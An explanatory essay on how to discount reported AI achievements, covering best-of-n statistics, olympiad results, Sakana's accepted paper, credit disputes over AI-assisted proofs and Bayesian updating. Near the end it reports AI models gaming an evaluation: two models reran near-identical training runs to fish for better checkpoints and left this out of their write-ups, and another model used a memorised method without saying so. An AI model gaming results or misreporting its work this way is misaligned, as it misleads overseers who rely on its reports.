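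Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
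| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula applies to one task with a steady chance of success, not to an average over many tasks. If a system scores 5% on a test because it always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, it will still score 5% after 50 tries at each task. Attempts by one model share its weaknesses, so repetition usually helps less than the table shows.

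### When the best of fifty is fair evidence

Reporting the best of fifty attempts is fair if the claim is about an upper bound and a reliable checker picked the winner. Lean, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so if it accepts the fiftieth proof, that proof is valid despite the 49 rejected ones. The failed attempts still add to the cost. At a 5% success rate, the first success takes 20 attempts on average, so it costs about 20 times as much as the winning run alone.

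A checker with a low error rate can still be too weak to pick out the right answers when most attempts are wrong. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 attempts right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept about 48 wrong answers along with the 50 right ones, so only about half of the accepted answers will be right.

Reporting the best of fifty outputs is misleading when people picked it and the claim credits the system alone. A lawyer who reads fifty drafts and finds the only one with a sound argument has done much of the legal work. A client who can't tell the drafts apart has only a one-in-fifty chance of picking that draft.

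Counting only one attempt can mislead too. A safety team that gives a system that succeeds in 5% of attempts a single chance to break into a server will probably see it fail. An attacker who can run it 50 times will probably get in, and won't need an expert to tell which attempt worked.

### The 2024 olympiad: translated problems and days of computing

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. The IMO is a good case for practising how to find denominators, because AI companies attempted it in three successive years under different conditions.

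Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the first medal-level result by an AI. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, later described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, solved three of the other five, including the hardest in the contest. Together they earned 28 points, one short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, acknowledge that in 2024 experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and that the computation took two to three days.

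AlphaProof practised on millions of variants of the hardest problems before it solved them. The number of attempts hardly matters to the proofs, since Lean checked them. The translation into Lean is a bigger concern, because some olympiad problems ask for a number or a formula, and a translator who wrote the answer into the formal statement would reveal much of the solution. DeepMind said that the program generated those answers itself. The claim that AI could prove four of the six problems therefore needs very little discount, but the claim that it performed like a silver medallist needs a large one, because it had three days and students get far less time.

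### Two scores of 35 in 2025

A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both solved the same five problems and failed the sixth.

IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, graded Google's proofs by the same criteria. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs. Google's arrangement was more independent, but the grading is not the weak point of either result, because both companies' proofs are public and any competent mathematician can check them.

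The weak point is that the graders could not see how the answers were produced. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not check how much computing the companies used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreements or rules governed the AI entries.

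The companies chose to disclose part of their methods, but neither said how many approaches its system had pursued in parallel or what the computing had cost. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying the model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Luong and Lockhart describe "parallel thinking", in which their model explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. They also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and included some general hints on olympiad problems in its instructions.

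Evaluators of the public models of the time disclosed more about repeated attempts. MathArena, a project that runs models on new contest problems, had each model answer every problem four times. The model chose each answer from 32 candidates by judging them against one another in a knockout bracket, so one problem could use 128 candidate solutions. Riehl writes that none of these models produced a fully correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one, counting the best of its four answers. Averaging the scores of the four answers instead of taking the best would explain the disagreement.

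Best-of-32 scores also badly underestimated what those models could do, so they were not an upper bound. Three leading models scored between 21% and 38% with this method. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, the same models checked and repaired their own proofs, and each then solved five of the six problems.

### Tao's altered exams

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded to the 2025 announcements on Mastodon. He argued that it is a mistake to treat a task as simply within or beyond AI's ability, because performance can vary by orders of magnitude with the resources, the assistance and the way people report the result. As an example, he imagined a national team's leader changing the exam for the six students. Most of these changes have a counterpart in the AI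 results.

| Tao's change to the exam | Counterpart in AI olympiad results |
|---|---|
| The students get days for each problem | DeepMind's 2024 system ran for two to three days |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Experts translated the 2024 problems into formal language |
| The students may use software, textbooks or the internet | Two 2025 entrants, Harmonic and ByteDance, used Lean; OpenAI allowed no tools |
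| All six work on one problem and share their progress | Google's parallel thinking, roughly |
| The leader suggests approaches and stops students who are on the wrong track | Google's general hints, though it wrote them in advance |
| The leader submits only the best of the six solutions | MathArena's best-of-32, though the model did the picking |
| If no solution is good enough, the team withdraws and nobody hears of it | Invisible from outside |

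Tao added a science-fiction version of the first change, in which the students still have four and a half hours but spend them in an expensive machine where months pass. This is a fair picture of a model running on many processors, so we learn little about a model's effort from the fact that it finished "within the time limit".

Tao wrote that students who would miss a bronze medal under normal conditions might win gold under some altered ones. He therefore advised against comparing AI models with each other or with contestants unless someone other than the competing teams had controlled the test. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

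Disclosing a method in advance lets readers count the failed attempts as well as the successes. Without it, a company can try several methods and describe only the one that worked, or fail and say nothing. The IMO coordinator similarly complained that a student's zero on a problem is published, while a company that did badly in 2025 didn't have to report its result.

Riehl objects that best-of-n resembles several students working separately and then handing in the best solution, which would raise human contestants' scores too. The natural reply is that, unlike a student, a machine can copy itself. If a company can run 32 copies for the length of an exam, so can any customer willing to pay, and it makes sense to treat the 32 copies and their picker as one system.

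That reply works for Google's entry, where the system combined its own attempts, and for any claim about what AI can do at a given price. It is less helpful when nobody knows the price. It also doesn't justify a result that people selected from many attempts, because the customer doesn't get those people with the product.

### Five easy problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised a different objection, which would have held even if both companies had published everything. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, gave the five that the systems solved in 2025 ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. He rated the sixth 50, a level the IMO had reached only twice before since 2000. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest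 had no problems between what AI could already solve and what was far out of reach, so it could not show whether the new systems had surpassed AlphaProof.

Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, because the systems had only one submission for each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The arithmetic partly supports this. A system with a 55% chance on each of five problems would get all five right only about one time in twenty, so the real chance on each problem was probably higher. But if ten companies had tried with such a system and only the successful ones had announced their results, the chance of at least one announcing five correct proofs would be 40%. The silent withdrawals Tao described therefore matter even when every published proof is correct.

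### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) reported perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP story. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. This was much closer to the controlled test Tao had asked for, although the reported conditions did not limit computing or parallel attempts.

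Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributed the score to dots-note-3.0, a model Xiaohongshu planned to release. But van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that the company had used a branch of that model inside an internal harness, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The August release includes neither the branch nor the harness.

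Anthropic was unusually clear about how many attempts lay behind its own score of 42 for Claude Opus 5. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools or a harness, and a panel of three AI models, which had to agree for an answer to count, accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, but human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each full marks. Anthropic had specified in advance that this would be the first solution in the packet, so nobody could choose the best one. One of the solutions had to be generated again, at a lower effort setting, after the model ran out of space.

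By a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after n tries without a failure could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 24 solutions, that is one in eight. So Opus 5 was very reliable on these six problems, but four tries at each are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), the coding-tool company Cline reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so DeepSeek may never have scored 30 in a single run. The 12 cents covers only the best run. AI graders awarded nine of the 30 points as partial credit on three problems, and losing two of those nine would have meant silver.

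Cline disclosed all of this and published the models' full output, so readers can work out how much to discount the result. The evidence supports the claim that a very cheap model can completely solve three olympiad problems, which would have astonished people two years earlier. It isn't enough to establish what a gold medal would cost.

Reporting every run of a system doesn't show whether its training data included the answers. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, ran a simple agent five times on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad and got a perfect score each time. Huang warned that the underlying model came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the solutions. If so, the five perfect scores show only that the model can reliably reproduce the solutions. Tests on the 2026 olympiad problems within days of that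 contest largely avoided this problem. They are also close to the last useful tests at this level, because AI systems were by then proving research-level theorems and a contest can't rank the several models that ace it.

### Sakana's accepted paper

Scientific papers are harder to check than mathematical proofs, so it matters much more who selects them. In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper produced by its program The AI Scientist-v2 had passed peer review. The program had come up with the hypothesis, run the experiments and written the text, and nobody had edited the result.

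However, Sakana's staff had looked through the manuscripts the program generated and submitted the three they considered best, taking variety into account as well as quality. The announcement did not give the total number of manuscripts. The papers went to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one paper an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed.

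Sakana disclosed that workshops of this kind accept roughly 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the conference's main track. It also said its staff judged none of the three papers good enough for the main track. One acceptance out of three is below the usual workshop rate, even though people chose which papers to submit. If each of three papers had a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about half the time.

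The result supports the claim that in 2025 a program could write a paper good enough for a workshop. How often it could do so is unknown, because there might have been three attempts or thirty, and staff who know the field removed the weaker manuscripts before review. A research group hoping to use such a program would need to judge the manuscripts itself, but someone who wanted to flood workshops with papers could submit every manuscript and leave the selection to the reviewers.

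## Dividing the credit for mathematical discoveries

The quality of Sakana's paper was hard to judge. The best-known mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't have that problem, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts or helpers it took. But readers can still be wrong about who made the discovery. "AI solved the problem" could describe a model that produced a proof from a single question, or a specialist who worked with a model for a year.

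To divide the credit, a reader should find out who chose the problem, who chose the approach and who decided when to stop. Deciding when to stop includes judging when to announce a result, when to abandon an approach and whether a partial result deserves more resources. The reader should also find out what earlier work the system used, how much computing it needed, and which people or programs checked and explained the result.

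### What Lean settles

Lean, which checked AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, works on theorems and proofs written as computer code. Once it accepts a proof, most of the remaining risk lies in the theorem's statement, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

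The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is a good example of thorough checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it on four grounds:

- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, the public library of mathematics written in Lean, and specialists had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
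- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

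None of these checks shows how anyone found the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but someone who saw only the code could not tell that a human had made the discovery. Lean code also omits the failed attempts, the hints and the cost, and even millions of lines of it don't explain to a person why the theorem is true.

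### The force most experts left out

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A solver can prove any of four official statements. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth when no external force acts on it. Proving C or D would show that it can blow up, and these two statements allow a smooth external force.

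According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether blow-up happens. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, saw that the force might offer a way to solve the problem. Tao (2026) describes their method as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow, which then amplifies them. By 2023 they had used it to make the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blow up. But the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, two competing teams then used AI to get a smooth force.

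One team consisted of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They took up the method in 2025 as a private collaboration, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean accepted the proof a week later. Buckmaster called the first version a language model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two planned to spend weeks making it readable.

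Buckmaster wrote that neither he and Alpöge nor a language model had started the programme. He credited its basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The AI tools helped a great deal in carrying out the idea, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen it and kept working on it through most of a year with few results.

### OpenAI's 88 hours

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) is unusually informative about what OpenAI's staff did.

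On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had a new model, still in training, that was doing far better on mathematics than its predecessors, so they tried it on every open Millennium problem and a few others. They ran it as groups of cooperating agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested to some groups the statements that the fluid stays smooth (A and B), and to others the statements that it can blow up (C and D).

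They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of them in about 50 hours, proving that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no external force. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Later, they had Codex gather each group's most useful ideas and shared them with the other groups. The group that succeeded had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

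OpenAI's staff therefore chose the problem, repeatedly decided which lines of work deserved more effort, and decided when to give up, while the agents found the proof. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no solution to the other five open Millennium problems.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported. Live Science reported the company's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, which few mathematicians could afford.

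The claim that AI solved the Millennium problem is accurate because the official wording allows a force, but readers may take it to mean that a fluid can blow up without one, which is a stronger theorem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof of the stronger theorem on 20 November. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), the proof relied on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released.

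### Where the two accounts differ

Buckmaster published his account of the dispute about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. He and OpenAI now nearly agree on how much people steered the model. Buckmaster recalls that OpenAI staff first told him, on 6 September, that the model had simply been given the problem statement. He says he learned only as they talked that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with easier ones and using enormous computing power. The announcement two days later described all of this.

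The external force made Buckmaster suspicious because he thought that almost nobody else was attacking the problem that way, and that a model would not arrive at the idea within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI's explanation is that it covered every official version of the problem, including the two that allow a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work. The force is therefore weak evidence that anything private reached the model. The details of the two methods are better evidence, and anyone with the expertise can compare them in the published papers. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, involves no force.

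The question about users' data is harder for outsiders to answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked whether the new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says staff told him that the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he accuses nobody.

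In its published reply, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Scientific American reported that the company denied all allegations about the proof's origins.

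OpenAI firmly denies looking up the drafts, but only calls it unlikely that its models learned from them. The dates leave that possibility open, because the pair had their Euler proof on 15 August and OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August. Knowing the pair's account settings would help, because by default OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data, while users of personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Only OpenAI can search its training data for the drafts.

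Even if no draft reached the model, the rumour probably helped. Hearing that a rival has succeeded is a good reason to think a problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler result. It also says that by 6 September the rumour had led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. It does not say when it began to believe this, so the rumour may also have influenced the choice of target. In fact, the pair had proved only the Euler result and had an unverified proof for an easier relative of Navier–Stokes.

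The two sides also give different accounts of their talks. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck pushed to leave Alpöge off the author list because he worked for Anthropic. In the end, OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

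In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of the prime numbers to a formula now known as the zeta function. His hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points on a single line.

Alpöge described the division of labour in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

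He gave one example out of dozens. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, which settles a related problem in a different number system by counting how many times a function vanishes at a point. This counting has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were already considering imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. The proposed chain was startlingly long, because its length grows with the square root of the length of the sum that the proof has to control.

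Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. So the earlier work behind this proof included another company's result as well as human mathematics.

His account is the main evidence about who did what, and outsiders can't check it against the proof. As a mathematician, he gains by claiming more of a famous discovery, but as an Anthropic employee, he gains by crediting Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

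No readable proof accompanied the code. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that Alpöge considered the 250,000-page AI-written draft "slop" and thought it inappropriate to dump it on mathematicians. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Mathematicians have started to explain the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously.

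### An algorithm that two people improved

The division of work was different in a result from October. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They had made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

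Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain is theoretical, since for a list of a billion numbers the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before any overheads.

In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. Someone who saw only the byline would credit two people with the discovery. The published theorem may also be stronger than the model's own, which readers would miss if they heard only that AI refuted the assumptions.

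### A table of contributions

Bylines are generally a poor guide to credit. Quanta Magazine found that OpenAI now signs its mathematical results as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists people. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper names "OpenAI" as its only author. In the essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this byline hides who supplied the strategy, what the company's researchers contributed and exactly what the agents did.

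The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement, says that credit and responsibility belong to people. David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine many roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, answered questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. The table compares the three cases by separating those roles, and "blank" marks a point that the public accounts leave unclear.

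| | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour | Alpöge, as far as his note indicates | Blank |
| Prior results used | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method; the model's own Euler proof | Stepanov's argument; an OpenAI result from October | A long literature on both problems; blank on what the model drew on |
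| Steering | Staff moved agents between problems and pooled their ideas; blank on the exact prompts | Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and the setting; blank on the conversations | Blank |
| Compute | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion tokens, several million dollars | Blank | Blank |
| Checking | Lean, using GPT-6 Astra | Lean, with several independent checkers | Two specialists reworked the proof |
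| Exposition | A 166-page paper; blank on who shaped it | A four-page note; no readable proof | A paper by the two specialists |

The missing compute figures matter most to anyone asking who else could do the same. A theorem that one mathematician can prove with an ordinary subscription has very different consequences from one that takes millions of dollars and an unreleased model.

The missing information about steering matters most to the claim about autonomy. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, and publishing them would supply much of this information. The 3SUM case has the most complete record of what people did after the model finished, but the least complete record of what they did before.

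### Does human direction spoil the evidence?

A sceptic could argue that these results reveal little about AI because people chose the problems and supplied the ideas that mattered. The Navier–Stokes case gives this argument some support. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

But every mathematician builds on other people's work. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, made this point about an earlier AI result, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but Gowers still did not think any human should get credit for the solution itself. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa knew their method better than anyone and had not managed to make the force smooth, so the missing step was evidently hard to find.

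Most of OpenAI's steering was also generic. The staff tried every version of the problem, started with an easier one, put more resources into what was working and shared ideas between groups. A research manager who knew no fluid dynamics could have done the same, so this help was more like restarting a crashed program than like Carlini's expert fix for the stuck compiler agents. It was also not enough to solve the other Millennium problems, although those got less effort.

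Another result from Anthropic, in August, involved even less direction. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and people offered it little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them.

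Human direction therefore only slightly weakens the claim that AI, given a promising strategy and a large budget, can find the hard missing steps in a major proof. It much more seriously weakens the claim that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, because a specialist supplied the starting ideas and their effect on the rest of the search is unknown.

### Is the human part now negligible?

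Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake and give the AI too much credit. They can quote Alpöge's awe at Claude, but he was describing the final stage of the work, after he had set its direction.

Alpöge's record is also evidence against the claim. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge, perhaps more than any other individual, has proved adept at getting new theorems out of AI. If the person made no difference, such successes should be spread more evenly among people with access to the same models. But Alpöge's job at Anthropic could also explain his success, since it may give him better models and more computing than most mathematicians have. Persiflage does not know how to divide the credit between skill and access, but suspects that both matter.

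An experiment could separate the human's contribution from the model's. A company could give the same model and budget to several specialists, several mathematicians from other fields, and a group of agents with nobody guiding them, all working on the same open problems. If the specialists did no better than the unguided agents, the human contribution to discovery would be close to negligible. Even a long series of famous successes by one person can't show that.

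People still do much of the work after a proof exists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned a model's proof into a simpler and stronger one, and Buckmaster worked around the clock to understand a proof that he and Alpöge already had. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics. By that standard, most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis remains to be done, though AI may well do a good part of it too.

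The kind of direction OpenAI gave is probably the easiest to automate. Codex already did some of it by compiling the ideas passed from one group of agents to another.

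## Deciding how far to discount a result

To turn the list of rules, adjustments, helpers, attempts and contributors compiled so far into a judgement, a reader narrows the claim to what the system did, works out which way each remaining condition pushed the result, and then adjusts their confidence in the claim.

### Narrow the claim

Narrowing a claim often removes most of the need to discount it. After the 2025 mathematical olympiad, the claim that AI systems could write proofs of moderate difficulty without a logical gap needed hardly any discount. Many people took the gold-medal scores to mean that AI could now reason like the best students, and that claim needs a larger one. Epoch AI read the proofs and found that the systems had mostly taken the obvious approach and carried it out correctly and at length. On the first problem, a person can notice that one line must run along a side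 of a triangle of points, remove it, and be left with a smaller version of the same puzzle. A reference solution covers this in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra.

Readers should not discount a claim for a restriction it already includes. The small hero pool, for example, is no reason to doubt that OpenAI Five beat OG at a 17-hero version of Dota 2, because the claim is only about that version.

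### Work out which way each condition pushed

A condition can undermine a result only if it made that result more likely, as help does for a success and a handicap does for a failure. A handicap that the system overcomes strengthens the claim. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rank is more convincing because it played with a restricted camera view and a tighter speed cap.

Systems can also add conditions that nobody intended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and neither model had seen its paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores at similar running times and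 excluded improper gains, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's gains.

The improper gains came from selection. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a weak method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 called these runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. The researchers discovered the purpose of the runs by reading the transcripts. A reader who asked only what the humans did would have missed this reason the results were too high.

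### Adjust confidence: an example with invented numbers

Suppose a company reports that its system succeeded at a difficult task, and a reader wants to know whether the system really has the ability. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Before the report, the reader thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the system has the ability.
- If it has the ability, the chance of a reported success is 0.80.
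- If it lacks the ability and nobody secretly helped, the chance is 0.05, because of luck or a careless grader.
- If it lacks the ability and somebody did secretly help, the chance is 0.50.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The reader multiplies the odds before the report by the *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the report if the system has the ability divided by the chance if it does not.

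With help ruled out, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of about 6.9, which is a probability of 0.87.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody helped, whether or not the system has the ability. A system without the ability now succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23. The ratio falls to 0.80 / 0.23, or about 3.5, and the probability that the system has the ability falls to 0.60. Successes with help account for 0.20 of the 0.23, even though help is less likely than not.

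| What the reader learns | Probability that the system has the ability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| A success, with help ruled out | 0.87 |
| A success, with a 40% chance of help | 0.60 |
| The same, and then a full log shows no help | 0.87 |
| The same, and then a log shows that there was help | 0.41 |
| The same, and then an independent rerun without help succeeds | 0.96 |
| The same, and then an independent rerun without help fails | 0.24 |

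Even a log that would miss a tenth of all secret help brings the probability back to 0.81 if it shows none. The independent rerun raises the probability more than a perfect log would, because it adds a second success. It should count in full only if the two runs could not have succeeded for the same wrong reason, such as the answers being in the training data.

The same arithmetic works for failures. If the system fails and nothing hindered it, the probability that it has the ability drops from 0.30 to 0.08. But if there is a 40% chance that refusals or a poor scaffold got in the way, and such obstacles would make even a capable system fail nine times out of ten, the probability drops only to 0.18. That is more than twice as high, which matters if the ability is dangerous.

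Sometimes an outside assessor has seen evidence that readers can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. This is better than relying on the company's word, because METR had seen the evidence and was free to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. But METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty.

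### Why running it again beats guessing

The weak point of the example is the reader's 40% estimate of the chance of help. An estimate of 10% would have given a final probability of 0.78, and 80% would have given 0.46. Two sensible people could hold those views and disagree for months. If somebody removes the suspected condition and runs the system again, they no longer need to agree on the estimate.

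Owen and Bye did this for a condition that lowered the result, the models' ignorance of the SDPO paper. They expected the task to be easier for models that knew the method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of it from training. Astra scored highest by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. So did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The extra runs show that the models had trouble carrying out an idea they had been given, whereas someone guessing in advance might have blamed the whole shortfall on a lack of ideas.

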